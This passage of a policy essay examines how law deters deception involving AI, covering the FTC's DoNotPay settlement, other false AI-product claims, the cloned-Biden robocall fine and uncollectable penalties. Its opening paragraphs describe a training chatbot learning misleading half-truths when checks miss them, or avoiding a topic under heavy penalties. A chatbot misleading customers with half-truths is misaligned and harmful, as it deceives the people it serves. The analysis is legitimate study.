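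Becker's cheapest solution, a huge penalty with little checking, is more practical here than with companies, because a chatbot in training cannot go bankrupt and raising the deduction from five points to 500 costs the vendor nothing. But some of the old problems remain. If the checks sometimes flag true answers as false, a very large deduction may teach the chatbot to avoid discussing cancellation at all, which is another form of over-deterrence. If the checks catch false statements but miss misleading half-truths, and half-truths keep 40 members out of 100, the training will favour half-truths.

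Noam Kolt is more doubtful in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). He compares AI agents with human agents such as employees, whom employers and the law control through incentives, monitoring and the threat of penalties. He argues that these methods may fail with AI agents because their decisions are hard to interpret and they act at such speed and scale. An employee who hears that a colleague was fired for lying to customers will usually take it as a warning against other lies too. Penalizing an AI agent for one sort of false answer may not deter it from giving other sorts.

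The two positions are partly about different penalties. Nerantzi and Sartor's penalty works only if it is part of how the agent makes decisions. A court's fine on the gym does not directly affect the chatbot, so someone has to retrain the chatbot, rewrite its instructions or switch it off. The gym and the vendor have little financial reason to do that, or to build in the deduction for lying, unless one of them expects to pay when the chatbot lies.

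## DoNotPay and other false claims about AI products

An agency can easily tell whom to hold responsible when a company exaggerates what its AI can do, because the claim is in the company's own advertisements. The claim is also easy to find if the company is famous. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a "robot lawyer" and sought publicity for years. It paid $193,000 when the FTC acted against it.

### What the robot lawyer did

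Joshua Browder founded DoNotPay in 2015 to help drivers contest parking tickets. By 2023 it offered about 200 services and advertised itself as the world's first robot lawyer, able to sue anyone at the press of a button. According to the FTC's complaint, the company promised "ironclad" demand letters and contracts tailored to each customer. Its website quoted the Los Angeles Times as calling the robot "astonishingly similar" to human lawyers, but the words came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site where the newspaper lets young people publish.

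A subscriber who wanted to sue over an assault typed a short phrase describing the incident. The service produced a half-page letter containing that phrase, a demand for money and a warning that failing to settle could be expensive. If the subscriber added more information, the chatbot replied with an irrelevant message about account settings. Another feature was supposed to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, but the FTC alleged that it did not do this.

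The agency also alleged that DoNotPay employed no lawyers and had never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. The service used ChatGPT, but DoNotPay had not trained any of its technology on a comprehensive, current collection of American law. The main charge was therefore that the company had no evidence for its claims. An agency can prove this without showing that a particular letter lost someone a case, which makes the charge practical to bring against sellers of untested AI.

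The State Bar of California began investigating DoNotPay in November 2021. Two months later, Browder assured the Bar that the company would drop the "robot lawyer" claim, but it kept making it. In June 2023 the company told the Bar that it had removed the phrase from its website and social media, but that November its listings in Apple's and Google's app stores still used it.

By then DoNotPay had attracted a lot of attention. Browder had proposed having ChatGPT instruct a defendant in traffic court through earphones, and in January 2023 he offered $1 million to any lawyer who would use the technology. The ABA Journal reports that this prompted Kathryn Tewson to start investigating the company from her home in Seattle. Techdirt credits her investigation with bringing the situation to a crisis. A company that made the same claims without the stunts might have escaped notice.

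### What the settlement cost

The FTC announced its case in September 2024 and finalised a consent order in January 2025 by a unanimous vote. DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Besides paying the $193,000, it had to email everyone who first subscribed between 2021 and 2023 to tell them about the settlement. The order lasts 20 years and bars the company from claiming to perform like a lawyer or any other professional unless it has reliable evidence. The company must also file compliance reports and keep records, and FTC staff may pose as customers to check on it.

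Several people asked the FTC to go further. In its replies, it declined to require audits of the AI system and told one correspondent that it has no authority to impose criminal penalties (FTC, 2025). The letters also describe the $193,000 as consumer redress, so DoNotPay paid no fine.

DoNotPay has not disclosed its revenue, but two rough estimates are possible. Insurance Journal (2021) reported that it had about 250,000 customers and charged $144 a year, which would come to $36 million a year. Malik (2023), in *DoNotPay*, a profile for an investment firm, estimated $54 million from the later price of $36 every two months. Both figures assume that every subscriber paid for a full year, and Browder supplied the subscriber count, so revenue was probably lower. The payment is 0.54% of the lower estimate, or about 47 hours of revenue, and 0.36% of the higher one, or about 31 hours.

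Deterrence depends on how much the false claims earned, though, and many subscribers had no interest in suing anyone. According to Malik, the most popular feature was a tool that supplied fake phone numbers for signing up to free trials. The $193,000 payment equals a year's fees from about 900 subscribers at $216 each. Sourcery's *Joshua Browder, DoNotPay*, an interviewer's page, describes the company as profitable. If half of its revenue was profit, which is an assumption, the claims needed to attract about 1,800 one-year subscribers to earn more than the payment, fewer than one in 100 of its reported customers.

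If the claims did attract that many, the break-even probability was above 100%. Lying would have been profitable even if DoNotPay had known from the start that the FTC would catch it, unless legal bills or lost customers made up the difference.

### Why a first offence costs so little

The FTC Act forbids deceptive practices but generally provides no civil penalty for a company's first deception, unless the company breaks a more specific rule. No such rule covers exaggerated claims about what an AI product can do.

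For decades the FTC had a way round this. Section 13(b) of the Act lets it ask a federal court for an injunction, and courts accepted that they could also order the company to return the money. The Supreme Court ended the practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about payday loans. A lower court had ordered the lender, Scott Tucker, and his companies to pay $1.27 billion. The justices ruled unanimously that the power to grant injunctions does not include the power to order such payments.

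The FTC still has four main routes to money:

| Route | What the FTC needs | What the company can owe | Available for DoNotPay's first offence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a rule | A knowing violation of a specific rule, such as the one on fake reviews | Civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation; redress | No rule covered its claims about performance |
| Breach of an order | An earlier order against the same company | Civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation | No earlier order |
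| Notice of penalty offenses | An earlier litigated order against the same practice, and proof that the company knew the practice was unlawful | Civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation | Only with proof of that knowledge |
| Section 19 redress without a rule | A final administrative order, then proof in court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent | Refunds and damages, but nothing punitive | Yes, after a long case |

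A notice of penalty offenses is a letter telling a company that the FTC has already found a certain practice unlawful. A company that continues the practice after receiving the notice can owe civil penalties, even if the FTC has never taken action against it. In 2023 the FTC sent about 670 companies, mostly sellers of medicines and health products, a notice about making claims without adequate evidence. It could send similar notices to AI companies at very little cost, although they would surely dispute whether old cases about other products determine what counts as adequate evidence for a chatbot.

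The earlier finding must come from a contested case, because the Act excludes consent orders. The FTC therefore can't use DoNotPay's settlement to penalise another company that advertises a robot lawyer. Settling saves the FTC time but leaves it with fewer precedents on which to base penalties.

Section 19 was the most realistic route to a larger payment from DoNotPay. The FTC would have had to win before its own administrative judge and commissioners, probably defend the result on appeal, and then sue again for the money. Even if it had won at every stage, it would have obtained only redress. The FTC did not explain in the order how it arrived at $193,000, but both sides knew how long the Section 19 process would take.

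A second offence is much more expensive. Suppose the start-up with the untested AI tutor earns $200,000 from its false claim and has a 5% chance of being caught. The first time, the worst it can expect is to repay the $200,000, so the expected cost is $10,000. If it repeats the claim after an FTC order, the agency can treat each day it continues to disobey as a separate violation. The maximum penalty for 90 days is about $4.8 million, so a 5% chance of being caught gives an expected cost of $239,000. This exceeds the $200,000 gain, provided that the start-up has $4.8 million to lose and a court imposes the maximum. The chance of detection should also be higher the second time, because the company has to report to the FTC.

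The difference can be large, as it was for Facebook, although its case was about privacy and not AI. Facebook paid nothing when it settled FTC charges in 2012 that it had deceived its users. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking the resulting order, among other violations.

The higher penalty applies only to those whom the order binds. DoNotPay's order covers the company and its successors but does not name Browder as a party. If he started an unrelated AI company and it made false claims, it would be a first offender. The FTC can avoid this by naming the owner personally, as it did with the owner of Gravity Defyer.

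### What other companies paid

The DoNotPay and Rytr cases were part of Operation AI Comply, a set of actions against five companies that the FTC announced in September 2024. The other three companies sold online business schemes, promising that AI would help customers earn large incomes. A long-standing rule covers the sale of business opportunities, so the FTC could seek money from these three companies in court. It alleged that one of them, Ascend, had taken at least $25 million from its customers. The law therefore treats a false promise of income from AI more severely than a false promise of legal help from AI, mainly because a rule covers the former. Even when a court orders a company to pay a large sum, the FTC may collect little, since it often suspends judgments against defendants who cannot pay.

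The FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, have settled several other cases over claims about what an AI product could do.

| Company and agency | Claim | Payment | Known revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay (FTC, 2025) | Its AI works like a human lawyer | $193,000 in redress | At most about $36–54 million a year |
| Workado (FTC, 2025) | Its tool detects AI-written text with 98% accuracy | None | Not public |
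| Evolv (FTC, 2024) | Its AI scanners find weapons and ignore harmless objects | None; some schools could cancel contracts | About $80 million in 2023 |
| Cox Media Group (FTC, 2026) | Its AI targets advertisements using conversations near smart devices | $880,000 | Not public |
| MindSift and 1010 Digital Works (FTC, 2026) | The same service | $25,000 each | Not public |
| Delphia (SEC, 2024) | It uses AI and its clients' data to choose investments | $225,000 civil penalty | Not public |
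| Global Predictions (SEC, 2024) | It is the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | $175,000 civil penalty | Not public |

Cox Media Group and its two partners sold a service called "Active Listening" to small businesses. The FTC alleged that they claimed the service detected relevant conversations through people's smart devices, with those people's consent. The service did not listen to anyone and instead used email lists bought from data brokers, according to *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (September 15, 2026)* (2026), a law firm's newsletter. A plumber who bought the advertising could not tell whether it reached people who had just been talking about a leak.

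The newsletter calls the combined $930,000 "monetary penalties", but The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026) reports that the money is meant to help customers recover some of what they spent. The Desk's account fits the law better, since this was a first offence under the general ban on deception.

Although Evolv paid nothing in its settlement, the deal may have cost it more than DoNotPay's did, because letting schools cancel their contracts puts future revenue at risk. The amount at risk grows with the number of customers who feel cheated. But this remedy works only for products sold on long contracts, and a school that has reorganised its entrances around the scanners may keep them anyway.

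The SEC can fine a company for a first offence, but in the two SEC cases, Delphia and Global Predictions paid only about as much as DoNotPay. Both firms were small, and the fines may have exceeded what they gained, though nobody outside the firms knows. Still, the amounts suggest that fines would not automatically be large if Congress let the FTC fine first offenders. The agency would also have to seek amounts that reflect the chance of escaping detection.

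### The criminal case against Nate's founder

Albert Saniger has been charged with fraud over his claims about AI, a much more serious consequence. He founded Nate, a shopping app that was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on any online store. Prosecutors allege that workers at a call centre in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. Inside Retail's *Nate CEO charged with fraud, used human workers instead of AI* reports that the indictment put the app's true automation rate at "effectively zero".

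The Department of Justice alleges that Saniger raised more than $40 million from investors, partly by making these claims. In April 2025 it charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud, each punishable by up to 20 years in prison, and the SEC sued him in parallel. He pleaded not guilty in December 2025 and was free on a $250,000 bond that let him live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). The plea is the latest reported development, and the charges remain unproven.

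Unlike a fine, a prison sentence cannot be passed on to the company, and it remains a threat to a founder whose company has run out of money. But prosecutors have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant meant to deceive. The FTC needed only to show that DoNotPay lacked evidence for its claims, which might be true even when a founder sincerely believes in the product.

The more important difference may be who lost money. Nate's customers presumably received their shopping whether a person or a program placed the order, while its investors paid for technology that allegedly did not work. According to Bloomberg Government's *Rising AI-Related Sophisticated Crimes May Invite More DOJ Focus* (2025), the Justice Department's first prosecution over false AI claims was of the former chief executive of MoviePass's parent company, who pleaded guilty in January 2025. He too had lied to investors.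 A founder who takes $36 from each of many customers but tells investors the truth has much less reason to worry about these cases than one who raises money on false claims.

### Whether lost reputation does the deterring

A common reply to complaints about small payments is that bad publicity makes customers leave and investors wary, so the company loses far more than it pays the agency. There is good evidence that this happens to some companies.

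Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied how share prices changed when British authorities announced penalties for financial misconduct. None of the cases was about AI. Between 2001 and early 2011, British regulators normally kept an investigation secret until they had decided on the penalty, so investors learned about the misconduct, the fine and any compensation on the same day. This made the effect of an announcement easier to isolate than in the United States, where such news usually comes out over years and private lawsuits follow.

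The researchers began with 341 cases and dropped those involving individuals or unlisted companies, which left 83. They then removed cases in which the news had leaked, the amount of compensation was unknown or something else could have moved the share price. For the remaining 40, they used the market's movement to estimate how each share price would have moved over three days, and compared that with the actual change. If the market's rise implied a 1% gain and the share fell by 1%, they attributed a 2% loss to the announcement. They then subtracted the fine and compensation from the loss and attributed the rest to reputation.

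| Cases (averages as a share of the company's market value) | Change in share price | Fine | Compensation | Loss attributed to reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | −1.68% | 0.15% | 0.12% | 1.41% |
| Customers or investors harmed (26) | −2.62% | 0.13% | 0.18% | 2.31% |
| Third parties harmed (14) | +0.24% | 0.19% | 0% | None |

Armour and colleagues put the reputational loss at nearly nine times the fines. If compensation is added to the fines, the averages for all 40 cases imply a ratio of about five. Either way, a company that looked only at the fine would badly underestimate the cost of getting caught.

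Some of the loss might have been profit that investors expected the company to give up once it stopped misbehaving. The researchers tested this by separating misconduct that clearly raised profits, such as mis-selling, from misconduct that did not, such as carelessness with customers' data. Reputational losses were no larger for the profitable kind, which supports their interpretation. However, with only 26 cases, the test could easily miss a moderate difference.

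Companies suffered no measurable loss when the victims were outsiders, as in failures to guard against money laundering. The researchers argue on VoxEU that penalties should therefore be much greater in such cases. Cox Media Group's "Active Listening" harmed both customers and outsiders. The small businesses that paid for it can take their business elsewhere, but the people whose data the brokers had collected without consent cannot, because they were never the company's customers.

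The results probably do not apply to a company like DoNotPay. The study excluded unlisted companies, and the median company in it was worth about £19 billion. Only two of the 40 cases concerned misleading advertisements. Smaller companies in the sample did lose a larger share of their value, but this finding disappeared with some methods of handling extreme values. A bank also depends on customers who stay for decades and on lenders who read the financial news, whereas a small software company can change its name or replace dissatisfied customers with new ones who have never heard of the case.

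Even if the results did apply, low detection would still be a problem, because a company loses its reputation only if someone exposes it. Investors valued DoNotPay at $210 million in 2021. A reputational loss of 2.31% would be about $4.9 million, and the payment brings the total to roughly $5 million. At a 5% chance of detection, the expected loss is about $250,000, so a deception that earned more than that would still be profitable.

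The size of the reputational loss in the study had no clear relationship to the size of the fine. An agency might therefore do considerable reputational damage with a small penalty if it names the company and customers hear about it. The ten companies that received the FTC's unpublished warning letters about reviews suffered none of that damage. DoNotPay had to email its subscribers, which reached them more directly than a press release would, but no one else received the email.

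DoNotPay appears to have survived the publicity comfortably. In a 2026 interview summarised in Podcast Digest's *The One Man Accelerator at The Four Seasons*, Browder said that it had 11 employees, paid dividends every quarter and had more money than it had raised from investors. This is a founder's account of his own company, and it is impossible to tell how many customers left without sales figures from before and after the order. But he also said that more than 90% of new customers came through search engines and press coverage, and someone who finds DoNotPay while searching for help with a parking ticket has no particular reason to look up its history with the FTC.

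## The fake Biden call and fines that cannot be collected

DoNotPay could afford its $193,000. Other deceivers have little money, keep it where American courts cannot reach it, or refuse to pay. The size of a fine then matters less than whether anyone can collect it. In the best-known example involving AI, thousands of people in New Hampshire received a phone call in January 2024 in which a clone of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, fined the man responsible $6 million. He was still refusing to pay in December 2025.

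### How investigators traced the calls

The calls went out on a Sunday evening, two days before the state's Democratic primary. The voice told people to "save your vote for the November election", falsely implying that they couldn't vote in both. The caller ID showed the mobile number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. Confused strangers rang that number during the evening, and the next morning its owner reported the calls to the state attorney general.

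According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), a political consultant named Steve Kramer wrote the script. He paid an acquaintance, a magician from New Orleans, $150 to clone Biden's voice with ElevenLabs software. Kramer also hired the firm Voice Broadcasting, which placed 9,581 calls in about an hour.

An industry group traced the calls back through the phone companies that had carried them. The trail led from Lingo Telecom, the first carrier to handle many of the calls, to Life Corporation, then to its affiliate Voice Broadcasting, and finally to Kramer. Life answered the investigators' subpoena on 7 February, 17 days after the calls. The magician went to the press later that month. Kramer, who had kept quiet until then, admitted responsibility three days later.

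The magician said Kramer had told him that nobody could trace the calls because the caller ID was faked, or "spoofed". The chance of discovery was high, but Kramer seems to have thought it was close to zero, and a fine of any size has little effect on someone who does not expect to be caught. He later testified that he had wanted to warn the public about AI. That fits poorly with his weeks of silence, but if it is true, he stood to gain publicity, and a record fine would have brought him more of it.

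### Who has paid

In cases with thousands of spoofed calls, the FCC usually starts from $1,000 per call. It doubled that for Kramer because he acted deliberately and did serious harm. It then multiplied the $2,000 by the 3,000 calls its staff had checked, for a total of $6 million. The legal maximum was $14,067 per call, or about $135 million for all 9,581 calls, but the agency reasoned that higher amounts were unlikely to achieve more. The FCC also had to consider Kramer's ability to pay, but he never gave it a substantive reply, so it saw no reason to reduce the amount.

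When the FCC fined Kramer in September 2024, its chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, warned robocallers: "We will find you and you will pay." The agency found Kramer, but so far he has not paid.

New Hampshire also prosecuted him on 11 charges of voter suppression, each with a sentence of up to seven years, and 11 of impersonating a candidate, each with up to one year. His lawyers argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it, and that the message never gave Biden's name. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on every count, as Ramer reports in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*.

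The League of Women Voters and three voters also sued Kramer. He did not appear in court, so in November 2025 a federal judge ruled against him by default, ordered him to pay each voter $7,500, and banned him from doing the same thing anywhere in the country. Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay that total of $22,500 either, according to Insurance Journal.

The companies that handled the calls reached settlements. Lingo settled with the FCC for $1 million in August 2024, half of what the agency had first sought, according to WBUR (2024). Life and Voice Broadcasting settled with the voters, and a court approved the agreement in May 2025 (League of Women Voters, *Federal Court Approves a Consent Agreement To Protect Citizens*, 2025).

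Lingo had good reason to cooperate. In February 2024 the FCC had told all other American carriers that they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo did not deal with the illegal calls within 48 hours. Lingo could not stay in business if no other carrier connected its calls, whereas Kramer needs nothing from the FCC.

### What an unpaid fine amounts to in law

Kramer can ignore the $6 million because he does not yet legally owe it. The Supreme Court made this clear in June 2026 in *FCC v. AT&T*, a case about phone companies that had let others misuse their customers' location data. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that an FCC fine binds nobody until the Justice Department sues and proves the whole case again to a jury, which may ignore the FCC's findings. The department has five years from the date of the order to sue. In the meantime, the fine earns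 no interest, not paying carries no penalty, and the FCC cannot hold the unpaid fine against the offender in its other proceedings.

The department therefore has until late September 2029 to sue Kramer. He loses nothing by waiting, and the delay reduces the fine's real value. For someone who discounts future money at 10% a year, $6 million in five years is worth about $3.7 million today. Although it is smaller, the $22,500 debt is more serious for now because a court ordered it and the voters can ask for help collecting it.

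AT&T and Verizon, the companies in the Supreme Court case, paid their fines, which totaled about $104 million, before challenging them. They argued that no carrier wants to defy its main regulator. The Congressional Research Service suggests that companies may now be more willing to refuse to pay and wait for a trial. If so, the ruling could weaken fines on companies that have always been able to pay.

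### Fines imposed and fines collected

Most unpaid robocall fines don't involve AI, but the FCC uses the same procedure for calls that use a cloned voice. In March 2019, The Wall Street Journal reported that the FCC had imposed $208.4 million in robocall fines since 2015 and collected $6,790, or about one dollar in every 31,000.

| Agency and period | Imposed | Collected |
|---|---|---|
| FCC, 2015 to early 2019 | $208.4 million | $6,790 |
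| FTC, 2004 to early 2019 | $1.5 billion | $121 million |
| FCC, 2023 | Several fines, one of nearly $300 million | None of that year's fines |
| FCC, 2024 | $6 million (Kramer) | Nothing |

The newest official figures are in the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025). Kramer's was the only fine the agency imposed in 2024 under the main robocall and spoofing law, although it received about 29,000 complaints about misleading caller ID that year. Neither the FCC nor the Justice Department collected anything under that law. (The figure does not seem to include Lingo's $1 million, which settled a breach of separate rules on verifying caller ID.)

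The FCC cannot sue to collect its own fines, so it has to refer them to the Justice Department. It has referred ten since 2018, including Kramer's in December 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), the department pursued only two of the first nine because it often could not find the offenders or had more important cases.

The government may collect nothing even when it wins in court. In March 2024 a federal court ordered Scott Rhodes, who had made thousands of spoofed calls, to pay $9.9 million, three years after the FCC referred his case. The FCC reports no collections in 2024, so he evidently paid none of it that year. Also that year, a phone company accused of facilitating billions of illegal calls agreed to a $10 million penalty but paid nothing because it had no money.

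The FTC has a better record of collecting. It has collected nearly $400 million from people and companies that broke the Do Not Call rules since the register opened in 2003, according to Orrick (2026), a law firm. That is an average of about $2.3 million for each of the 175 cases it has brought. The FTC takes its cases to court from the start, so when it wins, it has a debt it can enforce. It also pursues some large companies, such as Dish Network, a satellite television provider that agreed in 2020 to pay the federal government $126 million over telemarketing calls. The difference between the two agencies' results therefore reflects whom they pursue as much as how well they collect.

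One bill in the last Congress would have let the FCC sue for an unpaid fine if the Justice Department did not do so within a set time. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agency would have needed more lawyers. The change would help collect fines from offenders who have money and refuse to pay, but not from those who have no money.

### The judgment-proof problem

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell analysed accidents caused by parties who cannot pay for all the harm. A company whose assets are smaller than the harm it might cause treats that harm as if it were only as large as its assets, because it cannot lose more than it has. It therefore takes too little care and engages in risky activities that it would avoid if it had to pay for all the harm they caused.

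Suppose the vendor of the gym's chatbot can spend $10,000 on testing, which would cut the chance of a $1 million harm from 4% to 1%. The test is worth doing because it prevents $30,000 of expected harm. But if the vendor must pay for any harm it causes and has only $200,000, it can't lose more than that. The test then reduces its expected loss by only 3% of $200,000, or $6,000, so it skips the test. It will test only if it has more than about $333,000.

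A rule that punishes only careless companies can deter somewhat poorer companies than strict liability can. If testing frees the vendor from all liability, it removes a 4% chance of losing everything instead of reducing that chance to 1%, so the test is worth the money once the vendor has $250,000. Shavell found that liability for negligence generally works better than strict liability when assets are limited. A duty to test a chatbot before using it could therefore influence small companies that a charge for every misleading answer would not.

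The same logic applies to deliberate deception. Take a man with $50,000 who can make $20,000 from calls in a cloned voice. To him a $6 million fine is a $50,000 fine. With $6 million to lose, he would stay honest at any detection probability above 0.33%, but with $50,000 to lose, the break-even probability is $20,000 ÷ $50,000, or 40%. Raising the fine to $60 million changes nothing. (If the $20,000 is still in his account when the government comes for it, he can lose $70,000, and the break-even falls to 29%.)

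| Who receives the $6 million fine | Most the fine can take | Break-even probability for a $20,000 gain |
|---|---|---|
| A large company | $6 million | 0.33% |
| A person with $300,000 | $300,000 | 6.7% |
| A person with $50,000 | $50,000 | 40% |
| A shell company with $5,000 | $5,000 | None |
| An operator with nothing within reach | $0 | None |

These figures assume that the government collects everything it can after imposing a fine. If it pursues only two fines in nine, the man with $50,000 expects to lose about $11,000 after being fined. He would then profit from deceiving people even if investigators traced every call he made.

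Even a rich person can get into the fourth row of the table by using a shell company, which exists on paper and owns almost nothing. The owner withdraws the profits as they arrive, and the fine falls on the company. Foreign operators are in the last row unless another country's courts will help. The Congressional Research Service cites research suggesting that a large share of illegal robocalls, perhaps most, come from abroad.

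The use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is harder to trace. Investigators can ask ElevenLabs about customer accounts, but a voice model running on someone's own computer leaves no such record. Shutting down a company's service also does not remove the models already in circulation. Romero-Moreno's *The enforced technical mandate* notes that open-source video alternatives remained available after OpenAI closed its Sora app in March 2026.

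That matters less for calls like Kramer's, because investigators found him through the phone network, not the AI software. Anyone who wants to deceive thousands of people needs a carrier, an advertising platform or some other way to reach them, and a way to receive money if that is the goal. Investigators can use these services to identify who used a recording, even when anonymous software hides who made it.

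### Suspended judgments and early freezes

The FTC has had the same problem in its cases against companies that sell AI as a way to get rich. In 2024 it sued Ascend Ecom and FBA Machine, which charged customers large sums for online shops that AI tools would supposedly make profitable. The agency said FBA Machine's customers lost $15.9 million. In 2025 it sued Click Profit, which sold similar shops, and Air AI, which sold small businesses conversational AI and the chance to resell it. Some of Air AI's customers allegedly lost as much as $250,000.

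The FTC alleged that FBA Machine's owner had run the business as Passive Scaling until customers demanded refunds and sued, and then relaunched it under the new name with claims about AI. A fine on Passive Scaling alone would have applied to a name he no longer needed to run the business.

When the defendants in such cases settle, the court usually enters a judgment for the full amount that customers lost, and the FTC takes what the defendants have and suspends the rest. If they lied about their finances, they owe the full amount. This saves the agency from spending years trying to collect money the defendants do not have, and gives them a strong reason to disclose what they own. But a judgment of $20 million with $19 million suspended takes only $1 million from the people who settle, although the larger figure may still frighten people who read only the headline.

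Settlements also commonly ban the owners from selling business opportunities. A ban works on people with no money because a court can jail someone who defies it. It places no burden on honest businesses, but someone has to notice when a banned owner starts again under a relative's name.

The best time to secure the money is before the defendant knows about the case. In both the Ascend and FBA Machine cases, a federal court halted the business early and put it under a receiver, an outsider who takes control of a company and its accounts. Suppose a scheme takes $10 million from customers and spends $6 million on advertising and commissions, leaving the owner $4 million. If he spends or hides $150,000 a month and the case lasts two years, only $400,000 will remain. A freeze in the first week would save nearly all of the $4 million, so customers would get back about 40% of their money instead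 of 4%.

Even a perfect asset freeze recovers only what the owner has left, so, like any repayment of gains, it helps customers more than it deters deception.

Freezes can also ruin innocent companies, because the court acts on early evidence and a business that cannot pay its staff for a month may close before it can win its case. The receiver's fees come out of the money meant for customers. The FTC also needs a legal basis for recovering money, since a court freezes assets to protect money it may later award. It had one against Ascend because a specific rule covers business opportunities. After the Supreme Court's *AMG* decision, it would have had much more trouble freezing DoNotPay's accounts over a first offence that no rule covered.

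### Making owners and intermediaries pay

When a company can't pay a fine, its owner may be able to. American courts can hold an individual liable for a company's deception if he knew about it and either took part in it or had control over it. For the shell company with $5,000, also holding liable an owner worth $300,000 lowers the break-even probability for a $20,000 gain from above 100%, which is impossible, to 6.6%. Owner liability also removes most of the benefit of changing the company's name.

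Personal liability burdens honest firms, because good managers may avoid lawful but risky businesses or demand more pay to join them. The knowledge requirement protects most of these managers but makes cases harder to prove. Personal liability also cannot recover more than the owner has, and the FCC has yet to collect anything from the fine it imposed on Kramer personally.

Fines are easier to collect from carriers, and a modest penalty is enough to influence them. If Lingo earned one cent for each of the 9,581 calls (an assumption), the traffic brought in about $96, so a $1 million penalty would have made it unprofitable even with a 0.01% chance of detection. Lingo's settlement also requires it to check its customers more carefully. But carriers may turn away all unfamiliar customers, including schools and pharmacies that use automated calls to announce closures or send reminders, because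 they have little reason to check whether a customer is legitimate when the traffic earns them only about $96.

The FCC can also cut off a carrier without collecting a fine. Carriers must register with the agency, and other carriers must refuse calls from any company it removes from the register. In August 2025 the FCC removed 185 companies and then more than 1,200 others, according to the Congressional Research Service. Removal works equally well on rich and poor companies, but a small carrier with few assets can close and register again under another name.

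Payment firms can play a similar role when the aim is to take people's money. A scheme like Ascend's has to accept cards or bank transfers, and card processors commonly hold back part of a risky seller's takings for several months to cover refunds. If a processor holds back 10% of $1 million in sales, the seller cannot hide that $100,000. The burden falls on new businesses, which look risky because they have no history, and which can least afford to wait for their money. Holding back payments would not have worked against Kramer, because he didn't ask the people he called for money.

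Criminal law is a poor tool against such intermediaries. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* explains that prosecutors generally have to prove that a company meant to help the crime, not just that it knew about it. They convicted executives of Backpage, a classified advertising site whose staff had edited prostitution advertisements to disguise them, but dropped their case against FedEx, which had kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings but had treated the pharmacies like any other customer. A carrier or payment firm that treats every customer alike is closer to FedEx, so civil penalties are the more realistic threat.

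### Bonds and compulsory insurance

A bond guarantees in advance that there will be money to collect. The Foreign Robocall Elimination Act, which has two versions in Congress, would apply this idea to phone companies. The Senate version would require each company to post a $100,000 bond before carrying calls, while the House version would let the FCC decide whether to require a bond of up to that amount.

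Suppose a small carrier can earn $30,000 from illegal traffic and has $10,000 that courts can collect. Without a bond, a fine won't deter it even if detection is certain. With a $100,000 bond, it can lose $110,000, so the traffic becomes unprofitable on average if the chance of a sanction is above about 27%. Reopening under another name also becomes more expensive, because the new company needs another bond.

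A carrier does not have to tie up the whole $100,000, because an insurer can provide the bond for a fee. At an assumed rate of 3% a year, an honest carrier would pay $3,000 annually. Because the insurer might have to cover the loss, it will look into a carrier first, and may charge a suspicious one far more or refuse it. This moves some of the checking from the FCC to the insurer. The Congressional Research Service warns that the expense could burden small carriers and divert money from upgrades that would help them verify caller ID. The bond is also small compared with the harm a carrier can do, and would have covered a tenth of Lingo's settlement.

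Neither version had become law by May 2026. Both cover only phone companies, so a seller of AI tools or a business with a chatbot would not need a bond.

Compulsory liability insurance could do something similar for those businesses. Shavell showed that companies with few assets buy too little insurance when they have the choice, because part of the premium covers losses that would otherwise fall on their victims. Requiring full cover can correct this if the insurer can see how careful they are. The insurer could, for instance, charge the gym less for a chatbot that has passed a test. If the insurer cannot tell careful customers from careless ones, insurance may make matters worse, because a careless company no longer risks even the assets it has.

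This remedy suits chatbots that mislead people by accident much better than fraud. Insurers normally exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and if they did pay for it, fraudsters would have even less to fear. Small, honest companies would bear most of the cost, because individual scammers would not buy the policy.

### Prison and proposals aimed at AI fraud

Polinsky and Shavell turn to prison once an offender's wealth runs out, because even people with no money can lose their freedom. If a year in prison would be as bad for the man with $50,000 as losing $150,000, adding a one-year sentence to the fine lowers his break-even probability from 40% to 10%. But taxpayers pay for his imprisonment, and a conviction requires much stronger proof than a fine does.

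Kramer's trial shows that a long maximum sentence may add little to deterrence. He faced charges carrying up to 88 years in total but was not convicted. Although he admitted arranging the calls, the jurors could still acquit him if they doubted that New Hampshire's laws covered what he had done. A longer sentence under the same laws would not have removed that doubt, but a statute written for cloned voices might have.

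Federal prosecutors can bring many more fraud cases when the government makes them a priority. In November 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced a crackdown on scammers that targeted over 800 defendants, with action in more than 400 cases since an executive order in March. The campaign covers scams in general, not only those that use AI. At least part of the problem with the department's pursuit of two unpaid robocall fines is therefore what prosecutors choose to spend their time on.

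Some members of Congress want heavier penalties for fraudsters who use AI. The *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2024) would have raised the maximum fine for ordinary mail fraud with AI from $250,000 to $1 million, and for bank fraud from $1 million to $2 million, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced AI Fraud Deterrence Act (HR 10125)*. Its maximum prison terms, 20 years for mail and wire fraud and 30 for bank fraud, were the same as those in existing federal law, although supporters of such bills often speak of tougher sentences. The bill lapsed without a vote when that Congress ended, and a new version followed in November 2025.

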